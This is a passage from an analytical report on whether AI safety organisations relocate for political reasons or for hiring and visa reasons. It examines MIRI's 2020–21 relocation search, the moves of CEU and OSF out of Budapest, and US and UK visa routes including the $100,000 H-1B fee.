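The organisation is equally worried about politics in all three rows. In the first, hiring alone justifies the office, so the hedge against political risk requires nothing extra. In the second, politics decides whether the office opens, but hiring still provides most of its value. The director could therefore sincerely say that the office was for recruitment, and it would look the same from outside as the office in the first row.

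Features that a hiring office does not need, such as an independent board, local donors or duplicate records, can help distinguish a political hedge from an office opened to recruit. Each costs money or reduces headquarters' control, so an organisation that sets them up probably wants the office to be able to survive without headquarters. Their absence proves little, because a modest hedge might consist of only a lease and a few colleagues who could carry on.

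### MIRI's search for a new home, 2020–2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, is one of the oldest organisations in AI safety. It was unusually open about its discussions of leaving the city. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed its office, it moved most of its operations to more rural areas. That autumn a staff member wrote that MIRI was "very seriously considering" moving soon to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States.

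On 9 October Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, named New Hampshire and the area around Toronto as leading candidates. When someone asked for the reasons, he said he could not disclose them yet, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He had announced the possibility early so that others could allow for it in their plans.

An undisclosed reason for leaving the country, less than a month before a presidential election, is easy to read as political. MIRI staff did publish a partial list of what they were discussing, and most of it was practical: the cost of living, air quality, reliable electricity, immigration, and daylight. It also included the quality of government and the risk of things suddenly getting much worse, with a nuclear attack and a rapid change in how acceptable people thought violence was as examples. These are political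 fears in the everyday sense, but neither involves a government acting against MIRI.

The official account in December was vaguer. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) says staff had been weighing a move out of the Bay Area "for several years", because of "the housing crisis and other governance failures", the local culture and "tail risks of things taking a turn for the worse". It leaves out the nuclear attack and the violence. The omission may not have been deliberate, since an annual update has to be brief, but someone who read only the official version would have learned much less about what worried the staff.

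MIRI gave more attention to research conditions. Many of its researchers had spent the year living and working together in quiet places, and felt that they worked faster there. MIRI called their comfort with a location "a particularly large factor". The pandemic had also made leaving cheaper, because many of the staff had already left. Still, MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, against an estimate of $6.8 million, and attributed most of the difference to relocating staff and pandemic precautions.

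By May 2021 MIRI was searching mainly in the United States. Bensinger announced that it would very probably move and asked the public for advice. Its staff of about 28 had narrowed a long list to about 30 areas, with five favourites. MIRI had found a possible campus in two of the five, one near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 in Washington State close to the Canadian border, and the other near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, a little over an hour by train from New York City. The other three were southern New Hampshire, Austin and Reno.

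MIRI's main criterion was whether a place would help researchers think clearly. It wanted at least 20 acres, close to nature but within reach of a city. Political conditions were part of a second criterion, whether staff would enjoy living there. MIRI wanted a place where riots and political violence were unlikely and taxes would not rise sharply. It also wanted a government, at any level, that was highly unlikely to become "very anti-technologist" in the next six months or ten years. That last condition is political risk in the sense used here, although it concerned hostility to technology in general, and MIRI later campaigned to halt development of the most advanced AI.

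The shortlist suggests that the federal government was not MIRI's main worry. All five favourites were in the United States, so moving to any of them would have left MIRI under the same tax authority, immigration service and Justice Department. The move would have taken it away only from Californian politics and whatever disorder the staff expected in a large city.

MIRI's shift away from Canada is the strongest evidence for a larger political motive. Canada was the most likely foreign destination just before the 2020 election, but by May 2021, with a new president in office, it was only one of the places MIRI was willing to hear about. Fear about the election would explain the change, but so would pandemic border restrictions or the difficulty of moving 28 people through an immigration system. Bensinger's announcement did not say why Canada had become less likely.

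The strongest objection to the campus plan concerned hiring. Someone at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, wrote in a personal capacity that both towns were too far from major cities, and that this could seriously hamper recruitment, arguably what MIRI most needed to get right. They expected the plan to deter people with working partners in particular, since two careers are easier to combine in a large city. Others replied that staff could live in New York and commute to Peekskill on nearly empty trains. People who had lived at that distance said the door-to-door trip actually took about two hours.

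By 1 July MIRI had decided to stay. Blake Borgeson, the board member who led the process, said MIRI was rethinking its research strategy and did not want to pay a large moving cost based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. It planned to let more staff work from elsewhere instead. The favourite sites had also lost some of their appeal because Bellingham seemed isolated and dark in winter, and the Peekskill area had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

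None of these reasons was political, and Borgeson did not say that the earlier fears had passed. On the counterfactual test, politics probably did not start the search, because housing costs, the benefits of working somewhere quiet and the pandemic were reason enough to look. Politics may have put Canada on the list. It certainly influenced the criteria, but nobody has published which places MIRI rejected for political reasons, so its effect on the shortlist is unknown.

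In a 2022 debate about locations, one participant recalled that MIRI had wanted to save money and had quietly dropped the idea of moving because the existing community was too important to leave. But Borgeson had given his reasons publicly, and the main one was uncertainty about strategy. Second-hand explanations of why an organisation moved or stayed deserve caution, even when the events are recent.

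### Other debates about where to locate

MIRI was part of a longer argument among rationalists, a loose community interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI, many of whom live in Berkeley. *The SF Bay Area*, a page on the community's forum LessWrong, lists some of the earlier moves. MIRI arrived in 2005, partly to be near its donors. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in 2013. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, decided to leave Britain for the Bay Area in 2016 and went back in 2019. Organisations in this community were therefore willing to move long distances, and one had moved back, well before American officials began attacking effective altruism.

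In late 2020 another MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued against following anyone out of the Bay Area. The employee and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five, out of a local community of at least 400, who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. The employee thought widespread political violence was very unlikely, and that a car and a passport would be enough to get out in time. The employee also considered the countryside a poor refuge, because many rural areas are politically polarised and have high rates of gun ownership.

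The same employee set out what might change the recommendation. If California passed laws hostile to technology companies, or its wildfire seasons kept getting longer, the community should go to Boston. If it had to leave the United States, it should go to Oxford. A plan like this is better evidence than an explanation given after a move, because its author cannot adjust it to fit the outcome.

Others were more worried. One participant feared that the Bay Area would become more hostile month by month, and that the community would waste its best chance to leave together. Another argued for several centres instead of one, partly because a single centre would be vulnerable to a coordinated attack from outside. By that reasoning, spreading organisations out would make sense for the field as a whole even if no individual group gained from moving. However, much of the hostility people had in mind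 was social pressure over unpopular opinions, not pressure from government.

Politics also counted against some destinations. Several people suggested Singapore in 2020 and 2021, but others objected that it still criminalised sex between men. That law was a more definite danger to gay staff than anything people then expected the American government to do to an AI safety group.

In 2022 a group of effective altruists, two of them based in Tübingen, Germany, proposed nine criteria for choosing new centres: local culture, quality of life, business regulation, access to governing institutions, research conditions, immigration, time zone, language and the danger of war between great powers. Political stability was not on the list, although the last criterion overlaps with it and favoured places such as Switzerland. The group did warn of government hostility in Beijing, Hong Kong and Shanghai,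 where people who displeased the Communist Party could end up in prison. It gave no such warning about Washington, and saw the city's main drawback as having little apart from the government and think tanks.

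## Organisations outside AI safety that moved or prepared to move

In 2018 two international organisations founded by the financier George Soros announced that they were moving work out of Budapest, and both openly gave the Hungarian government as the reason. The laws and dates support their explanation. MIRI, by contrast, left some of its reasons unexplained. American nonprofits began looking abroad in 2025, when they faced less definite threats.

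### Two departures from Budapest

Central European University (CEU), a private graduate university founded in 1991, taught in Budapest but was registered in New York State. In April 2017 Hungary changed its higher education law. A foreign university could then operate there only under an agreement between governments and only if it ran a campus in its home country, according to Budapest Business Journal's *CEU forced out as deadline for govt agreement passes*. CEU had no American campus. *Democracy is out of order*, an analysis by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, treats the amendment as aimed at CEU alone.

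CEU spent 20 months trying to comply. It reached an agreement with Bard College in New York State and began educational activities in the US, which the local authorities certified, according to bne IntelliNews' *University founded by George Soros forced out of Budapest* (2018). The university could not meet the other requirement by itself, because it needed the Hungarian government to sign an agreement with New York State. The government had negotiated one but did not sign it.

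The law barred CEU from admitting new students after 1 January 2019. CEU's trustees gave the government until 1 December 2018, according to DW's *Soros-backed university set to exit Hungary* (2018). On 3 December the university announced that it would launch all its US-accredited degrees in Vienna in September 2019. Its rector, Michael Ignatieff, said it "couldn't wait any longer" to start recruiting for 2019 (The PIE News' *CEU forced to move to Vienna*).

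CEU kept its Budapest campus so that students who had already enrolled could finish there, so it had to pay for teaching in two countries, on top of the American programme that had failed to save its position in Hungary. Classes in Vienna were planned to start 29 months after the law changed. When the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the law in October 2020, CEU had already been teaching in Vienna for a year.

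The Open Society Foundations (OSF), Soros's grantmaking network, left faster. On 15 May 2018 it announced that it would close its Budapest office and move to Berlin, as DW's *Soros foundation to leave Hungary* (2018) reported. The government was then preparing a package of laws, which it called "Stop Soros", that would require any organisation advising or representing asylum seekers to have a government licence. In its announcement, OSF said it could no longer protect its staff and operations from "arbitrary government interference". It also said the government had spent more than €100 million of public money on a campaign against OSF and its partners, and that pro-government media had published false accusations about individual employees.

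OSF acted before the package became law. It had confirmed before the announcement that it was considering closing the office, and a Hungarian news site expected the closure by the end of August, DW reported. More than 100 people worked there, about 60 percent of them Hungarian. OSF did not say how much the move would cost, but many of those employees would have to emigrate to keep the same job.

Most of the Budapest staff made grants in other countries, which they could do just as well from Berlin. OSF also continued to fund Hungarian civil society groups. The licensing plan threatened those groups more directly than it threatened OSF, but a lawyer who represents asylum seekers in Hungary cannot easily do so from Germany. Being able to continue the work elsewhere probably mattered as much to the decision to move as the severity of the threat.

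Neither move was an exit in the sense used here, because both organisations already had an American legal base and were withdrawing from another country where they operated. An American safety group in conflict with the US government would be in a weaker position, because that government would also control its legal status.

### American nonprofits and their funders in 2025

By October 2025, some American nonprofits that work internationally were trying to register sister organisations overseas. *US-based nonprofits race to escape hostile environment* (Gawel, 2025) summarises reporting on them by Jessica Abrahams for Devex, a news service for the aid industry. The groups had lost federal funding. They had also seen reports that President Trump was considering a ban on overseas grantmaking and might remove some groups' tax exemptions or shut groups down over accusations of supporting terrorism.

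One Canadian law firm told Devex that demand had risen tenfold compared with previous years, and a British firm that specialises in charities reported a fivefold rise in inquiries. These figures are decent evidence that nonprofits were worried, particularly since firms in two countries saw the same trend, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone moved. Neither figure came with a starting number. If the Canadian firm used to receive three requests a year and one in five requests leads to a registration, a tenfold rise would mean 30 requests and six new organisations a year.

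The proportion that go ahead may also have fallen. A charity that calls a foreign lawyer in a quiet year has probably decided to expand, but in an alarming year many callers only want to know their options. Some will call several firms. Law firms also have a reason to publicise strong demand because they sell this service, and journalists have little reason to report on a firm that got no calls.

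British lawyers also gave reasons for the interest that were partly or wholly unrelated to danger. Nonprofits wanted to raise money from more sources, Britain was a convenient base for international work, and more American professionals wanted to live in Europe. The lawyers warned that a foreign entity could have tax consequences and would bring new regulatory duties. They advised clients to work out what they wanted to achieve and whether it required a new organisation. A group that mainly wants British donations, for example, might find an existing British charity to receive them on its behalf.

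Pressure on American nonprofits increased in 2026, with the Treasury's reported review of tax exemptions and the subpoena to The People's Forum. It is harder to tell how many groups then registered abroad, because charities' tax returns arrive late.

A funder can respond faster than a charity that has to set up an organisation abroad. On 8 October 2025 the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF), a London charity that works mainly on children's welfare in poorer countries, stopped funding American nonprofits. CIFF's *Update for our partners* (2025) says it was "no longer confident" that it understood American policy towards foreign funders, even for work outside the United States. CIFF would move its funding and contracts to non-American organisations until the authorities clarified the rules. Multilateral institutions headquartered in the US were exempt.

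CIFF was a large funder, with assets of $6.1bn (Hedgeweek, *Hohn’s $6.1bn hedge fund foundation freezes US grants*) that came from the hedge fund of its founder, Chris Hohn. It did not have to move any staff to avoid the risk. It could also resume American grants later, although that would not help a recipient that had run out of money by then.

Fox Business' *British billionaire cuts off funding to left-wing groups* instead presents the halt as a response to a critical report by Americans for Public Trust, a conservative group that investigates political funding. CIFF's statement does not mention the report. The two explanations are compatible, since hostile attention could have made the board take an unclear law more seriously. The criticism continued after the halt. In February 2026 Sutherland (2026), who leads Americans for Public Trust, gave written testimony for a hearing of the House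 Ways and Means Committee. She listed CIFF among five foreign charities that had together spent almost $2 billion on American policy fights, litigation, research, lobbying and protests.

CIFF's decision also gave its American partners a reason to register abroad, because a sister body in London might still qualify for its grants. A charity that set one up would be responding to politics even if the American government never acted against it. AI safety groups could face the same choice. METR's supporters include a German charity's pooled fund, and a foreign funder that followed CIFF's example would cut off a group's income even if American officials had done nothing to that group.

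### A German start-up brings its parent company home

Langdock, a Berlin start-up founded in 2023, sells businesses access to AI tools. In September 2026 it moved its parent company from the United States to Germany, an unusual direction. EIB's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) quotes figures from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness showing that about 10 percent of the EU's fast-growing young companies relocate abroad, and around 85 percent of those go to the United States.

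Many more German start-ups stay in Germany but set up an American parent company. *Quick bite US Flips*, a guide to the practice by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says American investors are generally most comfortable with a US company, and that having one can also make it easier to list on a US stock market or find an American buyer. In June 2026 it became publicly known that Langdock had this structure, with its German operating company wholly owned by Langdock Inc. in the United States.

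Three months later, a new German holding company had taken over all the shares in the operating company from the American parent, according to Steiger (2026) in *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?*. The holding company is a Societas Europaea, a form of company available across the EU. The German operating company still runs the service. Langdock says founders and employees living in Europe own 80 percent of the shares, but Steiger, a Swiss lawyer, points out that part of the ownership passes through trust companies and that nobody has said publicly who ultimately controls the business.

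Langdock says it aims to become a European "hyperscaler", a cloud company on the scale of Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, and to help reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It plans to invest in its own data centre, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Gegen den Trend*. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) puts the cost of moving the parent company in the millions.

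The company had recently considered moving in the opposite direction. In March 2025 its chief executive, Lennard Schmidt, called the United States "more dynamic when it comes to AI than Europe" and said Langdock could still move there, though it would keep its Berlin office (Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025)).

On the available evidence, Langdock chose a German parent for commercial reasons rather than out of fear of the American government. Its stated reason concerns the market it wants to serve, and European politics helped make a German parent valuable because customers there care about politics. Langdock also continued to rely mainly on American computing and AI infrastructure, whereas a company seriously worried about being cut off by Washington would have had to change suppliers too.

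Langdock paid millions even though it already ran its service from Germany and did not have to relocate its operations. A charity could pay much less because it has no shareholders whose stakes must be transferred, but it would have to deal with the restrictions on charitable assets.

### Wild Animal Initiative reviews its strategy

Wild Animal Initiative, an American research charity with ties to effective altruism, is a more direct comparison for AI safety groups. It promotes the scientific study of wild animals' welfare. A staff member writing as mal_graham on the Effective Altruism Forum said they were reviewing the charity's strategy "in light of the US political situation". They thought that conditions in the US had worsened for science and animal welfare, and that Britain and the EU might now be better places to build the field.

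The options mal_graham gave as examples ranged from extra support for staff to opening a British branch. The charity already funded many scientists in Europe, and most of its staff were in the US or Britain, so even a branch would have extended existing work. mal_graham did not list leaving the United States altogether, but did ask whether other American groups in the movement had considered it.

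Most of the post is about how hard it was to judge the risk. News reports described scientists as very pessimistic, but mal_graham could not tell whether the pessimism would last, or whether enough researchers would leave to outweigh the charity's original reasons for being in the US. They also admitted they were extremely angry about American politics, which was probably biasing the research. When a reader in Uganda suggested looking at East Africa, mal_graham was interested but replied that the charity's staff, language and academic contacts gave it an advantage in the US and Britain.

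Mal_graham was writing before the charity had made a decision. Even for someone inside the charity, political risk was hard to separate from hiring, because the main danger under discussion was that scientists would leave the country. A charity that followed them would be responding to politics and recruiting at the same time.

### What came before the moves

| Organisation | Was it singled out? | Law or official action | Deadline | Response |
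|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEU | Yes | Law in force | 1 January 2019 | Moved new students to Vienna |
| OSF in Hungary | Yes | Law in preparation | None fixed | Moved staff to Berlin |
| CIFF | By a private group | Unclear rules | None | Stopped funding US nonprofits |
| US international nonprofits | Some were | Funding cuts and reported plans | None general | Sought sister bodies abroad |
| Wild Animal Initiative | No | General hostility to its field | None | Reviewed its strategy |

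Langdock is not in the table because it did not describe a threat. Among the others, only the two that a government had singled out, and that faced a specific law or bill, moved their staff or teaching. A deadline mainly affected timing and was not essential, since OSF left without one. CEU had known about the law for a year and a half but committed to Vienna only when it was about to lose an intake of students.

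These two organisations are a small sample. They have the same founder and faced the same hostile government, and they are in the table because they moved. Other organisations have stayed after being singled out. OSF itself planned to keep its programmes in the United States and go to court if necessary, according to a Devex headline. In early 2026 Trump ordered the US government to cancel all its contracts with Anthropic, which had refused the government's conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. DW's *AI* (2026) reports that a German politician wanted to invite Anthropic to Europe. The company kept its headquarters in San Francisco. It lost government business because of the order, but it could still build models there.

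The organisations that left Budapest could no longer do their work safely or legally there, and could do it elsewhere. Being named by a government, even in an official order, is not enough to make an organisation move.

Senator Cruz accused GovAI of possible illegal foreign influence, and private critics attacked METR, much as Americans for Public Trust attacked CIFF. But none of the official actions described earlier was a law written for AI safety groups or an order that would stop a named group from working. OpenAI's subpoenas required answers but did not forbid the recipients to continue their work.

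Their position is therefore closer to that of CIFF or Wild Animal Initiative than to CEU's. Judging by these cases, a worried AI safety group would be more likely to consult a lawyer, look for foreign donors or register a sister organisation than to move its staff.

An IRS letter proposing to revoke a safety group's tax exemption would put the group much closer to CEU's position, because the letter would name the group, rely on a specific legal power and start a timetable for appeal. CEU's example suggests that the group would still spend many months contesting the decision before moving anyone. The group could also lawfully continue its research without the exemption if donors were willing to fund it.

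## Hiring and visas

According to the talent explanation, AI safety organisations open offices where the researchers they need already live, or where those researchers can legally work. Few people have the experience to lead this kind of research. When the nonprofit Resolution launched in June 2026, it wrote that a shortage of researchers experienced enough to found new organisations was one of the things holding back funding. An organisation that wants a particular person may therefore have to locate in that person's city, unless they are willing to move and can get a visa.

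### Why LISA chose London

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research centre, opened in September 2023. In their founding statement, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote that London had many researchers and engineers keen to work on AI safety but "reluctant or unable to relocate to the Bay Area". They listed visas, partners, family and culture among the obstacles. They also said the British government had made immigration easier for researchers, which was a particular reason training programmes kept bringing groups to London.

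LISA's early tenants included the evaluator Apollo Research and several of those training programmes. Many individual researchers also worked there, some without a local employer, and LISA offered its residents help with immigration.

The statement was partly an advertisement inviting people to apply for desks, and it gave other reasons for choosing London, including the AI companies' offices there and contact with the British government. But its complaint about American visas concerned long-standing rules, not President Trump's later policies, since LISA opened while Joe Biden was president, two years before the $100,000 visa fee. By the test set out earlier, that makes the visa problem a hiring constraint. Easier visas would not have solved all of the hiring problem, because some people would still have stayed in London for their families.

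### American visas for researchers

The main American visa for skilled workers is the H-1B. The job must normally require a degree in a specific field. The employer must first certify to the Labor Department that it will pay at least the usual local wage, then petition US Citizenship and Immigration Services. If the agency approves the petition, a worker who is abroad applies for the visa at an American consulate. The first stay is usually three years and can be extended to six.

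Congress limits new H-1B work visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Employers usually want more, so most companies must win a lottery before they can petition for one. The lottery takes place in the spring, and people hired through it generally start in October. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so they skip the lottery and can petition at any time of year.

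To qualify for this exemption, a nonprofit safety group must have research as one of its fundamental activities. Until January 2025, research had to be its main activity. A technical research group should pass the current test easily, but a group that mostly campaigns might fail. A for-profit evaluator has to enter the lottery. The IRS must also recognise the nonprofit as tax-exempt. If the IRS revoked a group's tax-exempt status, the group could lose its easy access to foreign staff as well as its donors' tax deductions.

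Workers lose the exemption if they move to an employer that is subject to the cap. Someone who joined METR on a cap-exempt H-1B and later wanted to work at Anthropic would generally have to go through the lottery. This probably helps nonprofits keep foreign staff whom AI companies could pay more, but it may also deter candidates who want the option of moving to those companies later.

The J-1, for exchange visitors, suits short fellowships better. A sponsor approved by the State Department issues a certificate, which the visitor takes to a consulate. A small research group can host the visitor and pay an approved sponsor to handle the process. The J-1 has no annual quota, but some visitors have to spend two years in their home country before they can switch to an H-1B, for example if a government paid for their visit. In the summer of 2026 the US government also finalised a four-year limit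 on exchange visitors' stays, which doesn't affect someone on a 12-week fellowship (McKenzie 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*).

The O-1 visa is for people with "extraordinary ability". A scientist without a major international prize normally has to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as publishing scholarly articles, judging other people's work, making important original contributions or earning a high salary. An American employer or agent must file a petition, but there is no lottery or quota, and the first stay can last up to three years. A researcher with a strong publication record has a good chance of qualifying, but someone who has just finished a first fellowship would find it much harder.

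Visas can also create the problem with partners that LISA described. The spouse of an H-1B worker generally cannot work in the US, at least for the first few years, and neither can the spouse of an O-1 worker. J-1 spouses can apply for permission to work. Britain lets the partners of most skilled workers take almost any job, which could decide where a couple with two careers moves.

### The $100,000 H-1B fee

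On 19 September 2025 Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. Employers had been paying between $2,000 and $5,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The new fee did not apply to renewals or to petitions for foreign students already in the country.

Two federal judges disagreed about whether the fee was lawful. In December 2025 Beryl Howell, in Washington, ruled that it was (Fortune, 2025). On 8 June 2026 Leo Sorokin, in Massachusetts, struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, ruling that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. The fee came back for a few weeks while the government asked an appeals court to suspend Sorokin's ruling. The appeals court refused on 24 July, and from then on the government could not collect the fee from any employer in the country (Barnes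 & Thornburg, *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*, 2026).

Trump extended the order in September 2026, and it now runs until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* reports that the extension did not remove the court's block. The government was still appealing Sorokin's ruling, and the US Chamber of Commerce was appealing Howell's, so the dispute could reach the Supreme Court.

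Lawyers disagreed about whether cap-exempt nonprofits had to pay the fee. An article in the National Law Review said they did not. But Boston University's *ISSO Scholar Communiqué* (2025) told departments that the official guidance did not distinguish between employers, so the university had to assume it was covered. McKenzie also reports that the order did not exempt these employers as a group. Barnes & Thornburg describe Sorokin's ruling as freeing nonprofit research organisations from the fee, which implies that they had owed it. A nonprofit such as METR would therefore probably have had to pay the fee for a new H-1B recruit from abroad during most of the ten months from September 2025 to July 2026, but would not have to under the July ruling. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *$100K H-1B Fee No Longer in Effect at This Time* (2026) says petitions can proceed as they did before the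 fee.

In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which would charge $103,265 for each petition that counts towards the annual cap. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) notes that nonprofit research organisations would be exempt. If the department adopts the rule and it survives in court, hiring from abroad will be much more expensive for an AI company or a for-profit evaluator than for a safety nonprofit.

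Even while the first fee was in force, it was small compared with the cost of an overseas office. A London office costing $0.6 million a year, as in the earlier calculation, would pay for itself in avoided fees only if it let the organisation avoid six new H-1B hires from abroad every year. METR had only 31 technical staff in total in the 2025 count.

The larger loss may have been people who were never hired. Only 85 petitioners had paid the fee by February 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *Federal Court Strikes Down $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). Some employers presumably used other visas or recruited people already in the US, and others must have given up. Large companies can also move the work abroad. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is one big H-1B employer that has moved to expand in India, according to BNN Bloomberg. A small nonprofit would have to start from nothing, whereas Alphabet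 already had thousands of employees there.

### British visas for researchers

Britain has no lottery for skilled workers. Under the Skilled Worker route, an employer gets a licence from the Home Office, then assigns a certificate to a person for a specific job, and that person applies for the visa. The job must normally be at graduate level. In July 2025 the government raised the standard minimum salary to £41,700 a year, or the usual rate for the occupation if that is higher. Experienced technical staff should earn well above this, but a junior researcher at a small charity might not.

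Researchers can also come to the UK without an employer. The Global Talent visa requires an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, or a prize on an official list. It lasts up to five years and lets its holder change jobs or start an organisation. Recent graduates of leading foreign universities can apply for the High Potential Individual visa without a job offer or endorsement. Since November 2025 it has been limited to 8,000 applications a year. The Government Authorised Exchange visa, for fellowships and exchanges, is a closer equivalent of the J-1.

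| Route | Who must support the application | Annual limit | Usual first stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B at a company | Employer | 85,000, by lottery | 3 years |
| H-1B at a research nonprofit | Employer | None | 3 years |
| J-1 | Approved exchange sponsor | None | Length of the programme |
| O-1 | Employer or agent | None | Up to 3 years |
| UK Skilled Worker | Licensed employer | None | Up to 5 years |
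| UK Global Talent | Endorsing body, or a listed prize | None | Up to 5 years |
| UK High Potential Individual | Nobody | 8,000 | 2 years, or 3 with a doctorate |
| UK Government Authorised Exchange | Approved exchange sponsor | None | Up to 2 years |

Britain's advantage is largest for people who do not yet have an employer. All the American routes in the table require an employer, agent or sponsor, whereas a recent graduate could arrive in London, rent a desk at LISA and look for collaborators. A researcher with an offer from an established Berkeley nonprofit gains much less from choosing London, because the nonprofit can skip the American visa lottery.

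British visas are expensive for the worker, though. In 2025 most adult applicants had to pay £1,035 towards the National Health Service for each year of their stay, all in advance. A five-year visa therefore cost each adult more than £5,000 before the application fee. Employers often cover this, but an independent researcher with a family might struggle to pay.

### METR brings its recruits to Berkeley

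METR has used the American exemption to keep its staff together. In March, METR (2026) posted two job advertisements for roles in Berkeley. In the one for technical staff, it said that they worked in the office three to five days a week and that in-person work was "strongly preferred". In both, METR told applicants without permission to work in the US that it could probably sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B. It also offered a payment towards moving to the Bay Area.

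In an older general notice, METR described remote work as "not a complete dealbreaker" for technical roles but said it expected operations staff to relocate.

The March advertisements appeared while the $100,000 fee was still in force. For someone hired from abroad at the lowest advertised salary, $285,548, the fee would have equaled about 35 percent of the first year's pay, or about 12 percent of pay over a three-year visa. METR advertised salaries of up to $503,116, so it could probably have afforded the occasional fee for a strong candidate.

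These advertisements appeared six months before the campaign against METR, so they cannot show whether it reconsidered its location afterwards. In early December 2026, METR's *Careers* page still offered help with relocation to its office and described an in-person trial of about two days as part of the usual hiring process. The page had no information on visa sponsorship, but METR may have left that to individual job advertisements.

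Because METR hires mostly in one place, it can lose candidates who won't move. Someone in London whose partner would lose a career by moving may refuse the job even if METR pays all the visa fees and the petition succeeds. METR has so far accepted this loss to have most of its technical staff in one building, though it makes some exceptions for remote work.

### MATS expands in London

MATS gave London a larger part in its programme over about three years. At first the city mainly hosted the extension, in which fellows continue their research after the main fellowship, and LISA provided the space. By summer 2026, some fellows with British mentors could also spend the main fellowship at the London office, though most of the group would work in Berkeley, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing on effectivealtruism.org. It also lists London as "available as a fallback if a US visa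 cannot be secured". An AI tool wrote the listing from MATS's page, so the wording may not be MATS's own.

The H-1B fee is unlikely to explain this offer, because MATS helps its fellows get J-1 visas, and the fee never applied to those. Delays at consulates are a more plausible reason. In late May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling new interviews for student and exchange visas for about three weeks while it prepared closer checks of applicants' social media. Waiting for interviews to resume would be hard for a programme that begins in June.

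MATS already had a London office when it offered London as a fallback, so taking in a few fellows without US visas was cheap, and the extra cost was mostly desks and housing. American visa problems made the office more useful, even if they were not the reason MATS had one.

For its winter 2027 programme (January to April), MATS described itself as "based primarily in Berkeley, CA and London, UK". A fellow's office depends on the mentor's preference, which suggests that MATS has grown in London partly because mentors work there, some of them at AI companies.

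In August 2026 MATS also began recruiting experienced researchers for a new Residency of six to 24 months. It will take up to 30 people a year, who can work in London, Berkeley or Washington. MATS will pay up to $25,000 towards each person's relocation, and those in London will be employees with a British pension scheme. London, where fellows used to finish their projects, is therefore now a place where MATS employs researchers for up to two years. The announcements do not break down numbers by city, so it is unclear whether London's share of MATS's people has grown as much as its role.

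MATS's presence in London makes the city more attractive to other employers, whatever first brought it there. People who trained there already have somewhere to live, a right to stay for a time, and contact with other researchers nearby. Fox and colleagues reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's institute had all hired researchers from LISA. An organisation that opens in London now may say it is following local talent, but easier immigration helped create that supply.

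### Resolution moves from London towards Berkeley

Resolution is the strongest counterexample to the idea that London is the natural answer to the talent shortage. It brought together researchers from the alignment team of Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how AI models learn. The British team had run a £30 million government programme to fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Resolution, briefly named Sequent, planned "a large in-person presence" in Berkeley, with other researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

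Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. With 80 staff, it would be larger than METR, Redwood Research, Constellation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined, based on the 2025 count. A large part of a British government team was joining an organisation that would do most of its in-person work in California.

Its founders argue that science advances fastest when talented people work in the same building and talk regularly. They give their own research as an example, because each team has part of what the other needs. Timaeus's mathematical work might show when to intervene in a model's development during training, but not what behaviour to aim for. The British team worked on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. That work could help set the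 aim, but researchers also need to know what models tend to learn on their own.

The founders consider this more urgent because they think AI much more capable than humans could arrive within a few years. Separate organisations that exchanged ideas only every six months would have six exchanges in three years, while colleagues in one office could have that many in a week.

This is a good argument for putting researchers together, but it does not favour Berkeley over London. The alignment team already worked for an institute based in London, and Resolution could have asked the people from Timaeus to join them there. Separate organisations can also meet by video, and more often than twice a year. Resolution itself employs people in London and Melbourne, so it evidently considers some researchers worth having even if they never share an office with the others.

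Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the AI Security Institute and had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving "for family reasons" to return to the Bay Area, where he would start a new nonprofit.

Irving said he left for family reasons, and the rest of his account supports this, although people often give family as a polite reason for leaving a job. He called the institute his favourite job so far, said that bureaucratic friction there had decreased in many ways, and planned to stay on as an adviser. He did not describe a dispute with the British government or a fear of it. If his family had wanted to stay in London, Resolution might well have put its main office there. His family circumstances were probably important but not the whole explanation, since other founders may have preferred Berkeley for their own reasons and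 the city already had many safety researchers.

In June 2026 several of Resolution's founders were working for a friendly government in a country with its own safety community, and the $100,000 fee was still before the courts. They still put their main office in California, although a strong fear of the American government would have been a reason to locate elsewhere. They announced this before the reported Treasury review of tax exemptions in August and the attacks on METR in September, so their choice reflects how they saw the risk in the spring. They might have judged it differently in the autumn.

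The talent explanation fits both LISA and Resolution. LISA chose its location for people who could not or would not go to the Bay Area, and Resolution chose the Bay Area because at least one essential person was going there. Because the explanation fits both choices, it is hard to disprove unless an organisation names the people it wanted and they turn out to live elsewhere.

### Whether a visa-driven office counts as political

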